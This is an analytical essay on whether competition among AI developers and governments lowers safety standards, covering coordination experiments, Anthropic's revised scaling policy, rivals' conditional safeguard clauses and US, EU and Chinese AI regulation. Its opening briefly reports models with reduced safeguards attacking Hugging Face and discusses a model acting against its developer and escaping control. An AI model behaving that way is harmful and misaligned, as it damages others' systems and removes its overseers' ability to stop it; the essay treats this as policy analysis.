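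Loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and people cannot stop it, is the most doubtful case. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity test, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Extra care at another AI developer would not have prevented the attack. But incidents of this size add up, so a developer that halves the number it causes reduces the total, whatever its rivals do. The least careful developer would set the risk for everyone only if a single escape could do irreversible damage worldwide, and even then the outcome would depend partly on the defences the escaped model met.

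A discovery in defensive research can be a best-shot good, since one laboratory's reliable way to catch a deceptive model could serve all of them. But defenses also have to be put to use, and a security patch protects only the machines that have it. Its benefits add up across separate machines. Where one unpatched machine lets an attacker into a whole network, they depend on the weakest link. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may give those who protect computer systems an advantage, and it wants governments to require developers, hosting services and users to secure the systems they control.

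### How groups fall to the minimum, and how some recover

Where the weakest link does decide, developers face an assurance game, since nobody wants to pay for a high wall beside a low one. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) tested such a game in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. In each round, every player chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and earned, in dollars:

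0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each player earned 1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 0.10. A player did best by matching the lowest effort among the others, so any common level from 1 to 7 was stable.

The large groups had 14 to 16 members. In the first round, nearly a third of the players chose 7 and hardly anyone chose 1, but no group's minimum was above 4. By the fourth round the minimum was 1 in every group, and by the tenth 72 per cent of players were choosing 1. Pairs who stayed together did far better, and most eventually reached 7.

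The payoffs help to explain the difference. Choosing 7 instead of 1 costs an extra 0.60 and brings in an extra 1.20 if everyone else also chooses 7. If each of the others chooses either 7 or 1, choosing 7 has the higher expected payoff when the chance that they all choose 7 is above 50 per cent. A player with one partner needs to be more than 50 per cent confident that the partner will choose 7. If the others decide independently, a player needs to be about 87 per cent confident in each of five others, and about 95 per cent confident in each of 14.

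Free riding brought no reward in this experiment, so groups with no conflict of interest reached a lowest common denominator outcome through doubt alone. When the experimenters made effort free, nearly everyone chose 7, and when they restored the cost, the large groups' choices fell again. AI developers have some advantages over these players, since they are fewer and can talk to one another, but they can't see the lowest level of care in the industry, and some of them may not want it raised.

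In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) examined whether a group can recover after falling to low effort. Four players acting as a firm's employees each chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. Each earned 200, minus 5 for every hour they worked, plus a bonus for every hour worked by the member who worked least. With a bonus of 6, groups typically fell to low effort over ten rounds, although each player would have earned 240 if all had worked 40 hours and only 200 if none had worked. The experimenters then raised the bonus, and many groups recovered. Raising it to 8 worked about as well as raising it to 14, and once a group had recovered, cutting the bonus again reduced effort only a little.

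Recovery depended on players who jumped to a high effort soon after the change and stayed there while the others caught up. In a companion experiment from the same year, *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations*, Brandts and Cooper found that groups recovered more readily when members saw everyone's effort and not just the lowest. For AI, this suggests that a modest incentive offered to all developers at once might be enough to raise safety efforts if each developer could also see what the others were doing. The experiments are weaker evidence that one developer can persuade the rest by example, because players earned more by following a leader, while a developer that values its lead over rivals more than safety would not gain by following.

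### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first safety framework, meaning a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. The policy matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before its safeguards were ready. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

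The promise had an exception from the start. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had proposed in 2023 that such policies let a developer continue if it thought the risks from rivals were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The developer would have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Williams and Freund recount that Anthropic's first version reserved the exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, required much less. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act.

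The exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the pause to be a firm commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the later rewrite, accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. Critics on the forums where the post appeared went further. One wrote that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding, and argued that a promise is not a commitment if its maker can revise it at any time.

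Anthropic never reached the point of pausing under the policy. In May 2025 it turned on its third level of safeguards, aimed mainly at people with modest resources seeking chemical or biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic was similarly uncertain about automated research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

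Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. It also dropped the promise to pause. The timing looks convenient, although Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for about a year. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the new version:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for action by others.
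- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company could hardly meet the requirements planned for later levels alone. RAND, a US research organisation, had called security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

Under the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards but moved protection of model weights against theft by states to the recommendations. It replaced the pause with a public roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

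Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, but none of the revisions restored the pause. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can pause even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, request an outside review of a risk report. Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must show the complete risk report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance, and must disclose when it has cut material from the public version.

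### What developers promise about their rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of its own researchers:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
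- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and will delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

The promises to delay therefore apply when a developer has a comfortable lead or when everyone in the industry is careful. They do not apply in a close race with one careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. That situation also led Anthropic to rewrite the policy.

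OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a required level of safeguards but allows the company to lower it if another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Rivals can also influence ordinary releases. When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether safeguards are good enough for such a release, it considers, among other evidence, the risk that other companies' models already pose. This influence is less visible because the public-acknowledgement requirement doesn't apply to ordinary releases.

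This clause may not last. In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" capability level. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first Critical model because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws, but still referred readers to the 2025 framework.

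Google DeepMind set the loosest condition. In the 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it reasoned that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless all relevant developers adopt them, and it presented those safeguards as recommendations for the industry. Whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether others did. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise in that passage to remain more careful than its least careful rival. Anthropic later separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry on much the same reasoning.

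### The argument for conditional promises

Anthropic's case against promising to stop alone has four premises:

1. The danger to the world depends on what all frontier developers do.
2. A developer that stops while the others continue will fall behind.
3. Less careful developers will then set the pace.
4. A careful developer at the frontier makes the world safer than it would otherwise be.

If all four are true, a careful developer could make the world more dangerous by stopping, and it should not promise in advance to stop. Karnofsky still thinks a unilateral pause might one day be the best way to raise the alarm, but he doubts that anyone can specify the right circumstances beforehand.

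Few would dispute that the danger depends on every developer, but one developer's safeguards can still matter a great deal when efforts add up, as they do for much misuse and for smaller failures of control. Reasoning from marginal risk, the risk that a developer's model adds to what rivals' models already cause, can also leave much of the total risk unaccounted for. Suppose that four developers sell similar models, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 11 per cent with all four on the market, 10 per cent with any three and zero with none. Each developer can correctly say that it adds only one percentage point. Together they would then accept responsibility for 4 of the 11 points, and no developer would accept it for the other 7.

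Anthropic has tried to limit this use of the argument. Its policy requires it to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies. If the comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. These requirements make the reasoning visible and harder to use casually, but they don't reduce the 11 per cent.

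The claim that **a developer that stops will fall behind** is most plausible for a long pause. Karnofsky believes that security against states would require a pause of possibly years, or something equally burdensome, and that some companies not far behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. But a company with a good model already on sale may lose little from a delay of a few weeks. Rivals may also slow down in response. In Gan's simulation they partly matched the slowdown, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms the leader sometimes pauses in its own interest.

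Williams and Freund also object that reporting an unacceptable risk while carrying on would not have the same effect as pausing. A pause would be a credible sign that the developer thought the risk was serious, and might prompt governments to act. Karnofsky replies that there is a wide gap between being unable to show a model is safe and being able to convince others it is dangerous. A company that paused inside that gap would seem to be crying wolf. His point is strongest for biological weapons, where long studies left the answer unclear. It would be weaker after an incident that outsiders could see for themselves.

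Critics on the forums also objected to treating the political climate as fixed. If competition was forcing Anthropic to drop a safeguard it believed in, they argued, its leaders should have said so loudly and called for a general slowdown. Williams and Freund argue more mildly that a company that blames a collective action problem should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. Karnofsky's own view is in tension with the company's, because he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. The disagreement matters because, if some rivals would rather race than have everyone slow down, they would not join even if Anthropic met every condition in its promises.

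The claim that **less careful developers would lead if a careful one stopped** assumes that developers differ in some lasting way. One forum critic replied that caution is not a fixed trait, because a cautious company that speeds up to keep pace with an incautious one has stopped being cautious. This is partly right, but two companies that release models at the same rate can still test and guard them very differently. It is harder to say who would replace a developer that stopped. If it were a company with similar safeguards, the loss would be small. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that at least one of Anthropic's rivals will sometimes hold back too.

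Every developer can also believe that it is the most careful. If five companies all continue because each thinks its rivals are less careful, at least four of them are wrong. Outsiders need evidence beyond the companies' own claims to tell which one, if any, is right.

Some evidence supports the claim that **a careful developer at the frontier lowers the risk**. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish such documents. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's framework also led the company to build much stronger defences against people trying to trick its models into helping with weapons. But these achievements date from before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so they support the old promise at least as much as the new one.

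Karnofsky thinks the defences came about because the goal was ambitious but achievable, not because of the threat to pause, and he expects the roadmap to work the same way. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of the roadmap's goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how its data-retention policies could improve its safeguards. These early results do not settle whether he is right, because neither was the kind of costly safeguard that competition would tempt a company to skip.

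These benefits have to be weighed against the pressure that a careful developer puts on everyone else. In Armstrong's model, a close runner-up makes the leader less safe, however good the runner-up's intentions. A developer also has a large financial interest in concluding that the world is better off with it at the frontier, and forum critics complained that discussion of the new policy had largely ignored this. That conclusion may be right, but the developer's interest in it is a reason to want someone else to check. Unless the Trust requests one, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that matters to the overall assessment.

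Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitment but not the new reports. Both judgements seem right. Anthropic has a good case against an unconditional promise to stop for years. Its case against promising short delays is much weaker, because these would set it back less and rivals might match them.

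### How the wording moves the standard

A conditional promise can raise or lower an industry's standard, depending on which rival it refers to. Suppose again that three developers would choose safeguards at levels 8, 6 and 2 on their own. Each then adopts one of two rules. Under the first, it goes at most 2 points above the rival with the weakest safeguards. Under the second, it promises to match the rival with the strongest.

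| Rule | Levels of the three developers | Sum | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule about rivals | 8, 6, 2 | 16 | 2 |
| At most 2 points above the weakest rival | 4, 4, 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Match the strongest rival | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 8 |
| Match the strongest rival, but the weakest developer can afford only 5 | 8, 8, 5 | 21 | 5 |

With a pure weakest-link risk, the first rule does no harm, because the weakest developer already set the level of protection at 2, but if efforts add up, the same rule removes more than a third of the industry's protection. The two careful developers may sincerely believe that their restraint was pointless, and if they have misjudged the type of risk, the public is less protected as a result. The rule also gives the weakest developer unusual influence. If it dropped from 2 to 1, the others would fall from 4 to 3, and if it rose to 5, they would return to 7 and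 6.

OpenAI's clause permits it to lower its safeguards but does not require it to, and it must stay more protective than the rival, though the clause does not specify by how much. In the example, a developer at level 8 could drop to just above 2 and still meet that condition. The only other constraint would be that the developer itself must judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. Google DeepMind's wording does not require even that small margin over the rival.

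Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards could raise standards, but it applies only when matching them has a similar cost. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. If that monitoring were significantly better than Anthropic's, Anthropic would have to try to match it, provided it could do so at a similar cost. If the same monitoring were twice as expensive on Anthropic's own systems, the promise would not apply. A developer with less money or less suitable technology can therefore stay at level 5 without breaking such a promise, and the developer itself estimates the cost.

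The default also matters when developers can't see what their rivals are doing. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy started from strong future safeguards and let the company lower them if competitors fell short. Its current policy starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two approaches could end at the same level. Without it, a developer that must prove its rivals are careless before relaxing its safeguards will tend to keep them strong, while one that must prove its rivals are careful before tightening them will tend to keep them weaker. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether its conditions apply.

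## Competition between governments: weaker rules, or stricter ones that spread

A law could resolve much of the uncertainty that conditional promises leave, because it binds both careful and careless developers and doesn't rely on each company to judge its rivals. But governments also compete with each other for companies, tax revenue and technological leadership.

### Four premises

A race to the bottom is a process in which rivals lower their standards one after another to avoid losing ground. Applied to governments, the argument has four premises:

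1. Firms can move to another jurisdiction.
2. Rules affect where they go.
3. Governments weaken their rules to attract firms or keep them.
4. No jurisdiction's market is so valuable that firms would accept strict rules to stay in it.

The argument became famous in company law, which fits these premises unusually well. An American company can register in Delaware without moving any employees there, and still sell in every state. Delaware law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. In 1974 William Cary, a law professor and former chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that Delaware's income from registrations had led the state to favour managers. As Ahdieh (2012) recounts, Cary believed that states had joined in a "race for the bottom" in protecting shareholders against managers' abuses. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

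Ralph Winter replied three years later that the same competition gives shareholders what they want. If a state let managers exploit shareholders, investors would pay less for shares in its companies, and managers who needed to raise money would register their companies in another state. This works because investors can pay less for shares that carry more risk. People harmed by an AI model they have never used can't do that, so Winter's defence is much weaker for AI.

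Tiebout (1956) had already made a more general case for competition between governments in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*. He imagined city residents moving to the suburbs, where one wants good schools, another wants a municipal golf course, and each chooses the community whose services and taxes suit them best. Moving reveals what people want, whereas people asked directly how much they value a public service may understate it in order to free-ride.

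Tiebout's model assumes that people move freely, know what every community offers, have many communities to choose from and don't depend on a local job. It also assumes that each community has an ideal size and tries to reach it, and that no community's services help or harm its neighbours. AI breaks the last assumption, because a country that is lenient with a careless developer keeps the jobs and tax revenue but shares the danger with everyone else. Even if every country had the rules its own residents wanted, those rules could be too weak for the world as a whole. Tiebout accepted that communities might need to join together where such spillovers were large.

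### When a large market pulls standards up

The political scientist David Vogel described the opposite process, which he called the California effect after that state's limits on car exhaust. Carmakers could not afford to stop selling in California, so they built cars that met its limits. They then had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere, and other states adopted those limits. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, reports Vogel's view that competition between jurisdictions often leads to stricter environmental standards. This is a race to the top, in which one actor's higher standard leads rivals to raise theirs.

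The effect needs a large market, and it is stronger for rules about a product than for rules about how a firm makes it. A limit on exhaust applies to every car sold in California, wherever it was made, but a limit on factory smoke gives the firm a reason to build its factory elsewhere. Exports can spread standards between countries in a similar way. Saikawa's *Policy Diffusion of Automobile Emission Standards* cites an argument by Prakash and Potoski that countries adopt ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental standard, when their major export markets have done so.

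Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, gave the name Brussels effect to the European Union's ability to shape business conduct worldwide, even where no other government copies its rules. She identified five conditions:

- The EU's market is too large for firms to give up.
- Its regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce the rules.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to European consumers.
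- It costs firms more to run separate versions than to follow the strictest rule everywhere.

In a hypothetical example, a safeguard costs a developer 40 to build, and the developer earns 30 in a small country and 300 in the EU. If only the small country requires the safeguard, the developer leaves that country. If the EU requires it, the developer builds it and stays. Using the safeguard in the rest of the world would then cost another 5. The developer does so if maintaining a separate version without the safeguard would cost 10, but if a separate version would cost only 2, it uses the safeguard only in the EU.

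Some AI safeguards are easier than others to confine to one market. A dangerous-capability test applies to the model itself, so a developer that runs one for Europe can also use the results when making decisions about sales in Brazil. Filters on what users may ask are easier to switch on and off by country. Developers can also keep a product out of Europe for a while, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some models that could process images, citing regulatory uncertainty.

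Another limit, more important for frontier models, is that the EU's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market. Even a government with a very large market therefore has little influence over a model that its developer uses internally but does not yet sell.

### Testing for a race

Researchers usually look for regulatory races by estimating how far one government's standard depends on its competitors':

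own standard = δ × (weighted average of competitors' standards) + effects of other factors

If δ is positive, governments move in the same direction as their competitors. Both a race to the bottom and a race to the top would produce a positive δ, so researchers need further evidence to tell them apart.

*Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky, 2007) studied how American states enforced federal laws on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. The federal government sets the standards, but states do most of the enforcement. In 2003 they carried out 96 per cent of inspections under the Clean Water Act, according to a companion paper, *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky, 2007). The companion paper used the same data for 48 states and measured enforcement by the number of inspections, and of warnings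 and penalties, per regulated facility.

In a race to the bottom, a state should respond to changes by its competitors only when they inspect less than it does. If a state inspects half its factories each year and its competitors cut their inspections from 40 per cent to 30 per cent, it is under pressure to follow. But a state that inspects fewer factories than its competitors already has an advantage, so it has no competitive reason to inspect more when they do. Konisky found that states responded in both situations. In the companion paper he judged the case for a race to the top "equally as compelling" as the case for a race to the bottom. Good Authority, a political science website, quotes his suggestion that states may advertise a clean environment to attract service industries, or may be coordinating their policies.

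Later work has made the pessimistic reading more convincing. Woods (2006) had already found, in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, that states adjusted their enforcement of mining rules when it was stricter than their competitors', and Konisky notes in his companion paper that they did not respond when competitors were stricter. Konisky and Woods then examined 35 years of enforcement of mining and air pollution rules in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, and found the lopsided pattern in both. The longer study deserves more weight, although it covers a different mix of laws from the 2007 study.

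For AI, this research suggests that a common law won't prevent a race if each state decides how strictly to enforce it. Officials may compete even if firms take little notice of enforcement. In a survey by Konisky, almost half of senior state environmental officials believed enforcement was an important factor in where industry built new facilities.

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, compared labour standards in 135 countries over 17 years. They found that a country tended to lower its standards when other countries' standards fell. The link was more evident in enforcement than in the laws themselves, and strongest among developing countries with weak standards.

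*A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011), a draft paper covering 148 countries, estimates how much a country lowers its labour standards when others lower theirs. It uses an index built from 37 kinds of violation, such as restrictions on strikes, and gives larger economies more weight. If all other countries lowered their standards by one point, a country would lower its own by 0.41 points. A typical fall elsewhere (one standard deviation) would lower a country's standards by 3.8 per cent. Each reaction also prompts others. If some outside pressure cut every country's standards by one point, the first round of reactions would take off another 0.41, the next 0.17, and so on, for a total of about 1.7 points before any carry-over into later years. On this estimate, competition makes a decline worse but doesn't push standards to zero.

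The finding is disputed. In the draft, the link became negative when Davies and Vadlamannati allowed for influences common to all countries in each year, though they argue that the way the competitors' average is built biases this approach. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, object that earlier studies did not separate reactions to falling standards from reactions to rising ones. When they looked only at falls among countries competing to export similar goods, they found no race to the bottom. They did not test competition for foreign investment, which was what Davies and Vadlamannati had in mind. On investment, Olney (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom?*, directly supports two of the premises, finding that weaker employment protection attracted more foreign investment, especially of the more mobile kinds, and that countries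 undercut each other's rules.

A list of AI laws may therefore be a poor guide to whether governments are competing. A government can pass a demanding law to improve its reputation and then give the regulator no staff. The labour evidence also suggests that competitive pressure is greatest where standards are already weak. If the same holds for AI, countries trying to attract their first large AI investments would feel it more than the EU or California.

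Evidence of competition is strongest for corporate tax. *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) studied 21 countries from 1982 to 1999. It examined headline rates, which affect where multinationals report their profits, and the effective tax on new investment, which affects how much they invest in each country. Countries responded to each other on both, but only if they had no controls on the movement of capital. Relaxing those controls explained almost all of the fall in tax rates that the study's model predicted, and actual rates fell in line with that prediction.

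Governments sometimes admit to this competition. Devereux recounts in *Tax Competition* that the British government announced in 2010 that it wanted the most competitive corporate tax in the G20, and then cut the rate from 28 to 20 per cent. But Devereux and Loretz (2012), in *What do we know about corporate tax competition?*, point out that such competition has not driven taxes on mobile capital to zero, although the simplest theory predicts that it will. One explanation they review is that firms gain from being near other firms, so a region with a cluster of firms can tax them more, as long as the extra tax is less than what they would lose by leaving.

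The San Francisco area's cluster of AI developers, engineers and investors probably gives California the same kind of freedom. Data centres can go wherever there is land and cheap power, so rules on them are more exposed to competition than rules on developers. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a United Nations University article from 2026, warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome may move their work to laxer jurisdictions, but gives no example of one that has. The tax research makes this warning plausible only for activities that are easy to move, and only if moving exempts the developer from the rule.

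### Which way AI laws have moved

In 2024, before California passed its present law, its legislature approved a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and to hire independent auditors every year. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. But the bill would have applied to any covered developer doing business in California, so a company could not have escaped it by moving its headquarters to Texas. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

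A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers, the law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. It is weaker than the vetoed bill but clearly stronger than the earlier rules, which left these matters to the companies.

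New York's RAISE Act lost some of its strongest provisions after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The legislature's version would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments removed the bar on release, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text close to California's law. New York kept a shorter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

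Hochul presented the final version as a common benchmark with California. This is a less familiar side of the California effect. Once a large state has a law that companies can accept, the companies can ask other states to adopt the same text, and a state with a stricter bill then weakens it to match. The amendments could also have causes other than competition for firms. About a week before Hochul signed, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so New York also had reason to fear that a law very different from California's would attract a lawsuit. Industry lobbying could have produced the same amendments without any company threatening to leave.

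Illinois went further than either. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. California had rejected the idea in 2024. None of the leading developers is based in Illinois, so the state had fewer jobs to lose by being strict. It is also too large a market for them to give up, and an audit of a company's safety practices would be useful in every other state. These are close to the conditions for a race to the top, though one state's law doesn't establish that others will follow.

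The European Union has relaxed some of its AI rules and tightened others. Its Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, amended the AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, mostly those used in sensitive settings such as hiring, credit and medical devices. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of people.

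The first argument for the delay was competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in a 2024 report for the European Commission that regulation was holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, signed a letter asking for a two-year pause. The second argument was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. A government with no foreign rivals might also have postponed the duties for that reason. But the companies' letter shows that foreign competition was part of the case, even though few of its signatories could have left the European market.

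The EU still has rules for frontier AI despite the delay. Its separate duties for general-purpose models, which cover the frontier developers' main products, stayed on schedule. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

These laws don't fit a simple race to the bottom. California and Illinois now require more than they did in 2024, and so will New York from January 2027. Lawmakers mostly gave up rules that could have stopped or delayed a product, while the requirements they added were mostly for disclosure and outside checking. One would expect this pattern if governments worry more about slowing firms down than about firms leaving. It doesn't show whether the penalties are large enough to make these companies comply.

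### Floors, ceilings and preemption

Congress could override all the state laws through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It could set a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which is a maximum that they may not. Suppose three states want safety standards of 2, 5 and 8, and Congress is considering a standard of 4.

| Federal approach | First state | Second state | Third state |
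|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Floor at 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Floor and ceiling both at 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| States barred from acting, no federal standard | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ceiling might do more harm than the table shows. If developers find it cheapest to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, the third state's standard of 8 already protects people in the other two. A ceiling would then lower the country's real standard from 8 to 4. It would also prevent states from testing ideas such as the Illinois audits before Congress is ready to consider them.

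In 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting any federal safety rules in their place. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1.

By late 2026 the argument had moved on to what a federal law should contain. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

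Anthropic's chief executive took a clearer position the following month. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer), a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing (limiting how fast AI capabilities improve so that safety work can keep up). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that such a law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", and that compliance should not protect companies from liability for harm. Amodei would leave states free to go further "in most areas". The words "primarily" and "most" leave room for considerable preemption of state law, so the effect would depend on which areas a bill listed.

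The case for a single national rule is serious. A frontier model is the same product in every state, and the dangers that most concern legislators cross state lines. Fifty laws could mean fifty definitions of an incident and fifty deadlines for reporting one. Federal agencies also know more than states about weapons and foreign intelligence services. And if California has the strictest rule and developers follow it everywhere, people in Wyoming live under a law made by legislators they can't vote for.

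Duplicate paperwork is a real burden, and the United Nations University article argues that a patchwork of rules favours large firms, which can afford the lawyers. But New York's law covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it already exempts small companies. Congress could remove much of the duplication by letting a single report satisfy every state, without limiting what safeguards states may require. Mowshowitz would accept federal preemption of state laws in matters such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety, but for frontier models would limit it to the specific points a federal law already covers. That division seems better as long as the federal standard is weak or untested. If Congress passed a strong law and kept it up to date, the case for letting every state add to it would be weaker.

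States can also turn a federal floor into a ceiling without Congress acting. Many American states have passed laws that forbid their own environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires, and economic competition between states helped these laws spread (Woods 2021, *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*). A federal floor for AI would protect a state's right to set stricter rules, but some states might give up that right to attract business.

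### Would American rules hand the lead to China?

Opponents of American AI regulation often argue that it would let China take the lead. This argument assumes only that regulation would slow American developers but not Chinese ones, so it applies even if no company relocates.

The best evidence for it is how short the American lead has been. DeepSeek's R1, which works through problems step by step, appeared only four months after OpenAI previewed its first model of that kind. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on a popular ranking by users had shrunk from 9.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent in about a year. Late in 2026 the leading Chinese models were still only months behind. Losing the lead could also matter a great deal. Amodei, who wants more regulation, insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first,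 and this is one of his reasons for opposing a complete pause.

Whether a rule would use up that lead depends on the kind of delay it causes. Suppose American developers are 26 weeks ahead. A rule that delays them once by three weeks leaves them 23 weeks ahead. If it delays each of four releases a year by three weeks, and none of that time overlaps with work on the next model, the lead shrinks by 12 weeks a year and is gone in a little over two years. Most of this loss disappears if testers can examine one model while engineers build the next. Existing state laws mainly concern publishing, reporting and auditing, and none sets a waiting period before release, so their effect on the race with China is probably very small.

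The argument also depends on Chinese developers facing no comparable burden. Since 2023, China has required many public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. These rules mostly cover political content and don't make Chinese models safe in the sense that American legislators intend, but complying with them takes time and money. American rules can also bind Chinese developers if they apply to everyone who sells in the United States, though they would do little about a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

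China's speed may depend partly on American progress. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. If such copying is important, slower progress by the leading American developers would also slow the developers following them. But its importance is uncertain, and a follower that relied on copying could still catch up while the leader waited.

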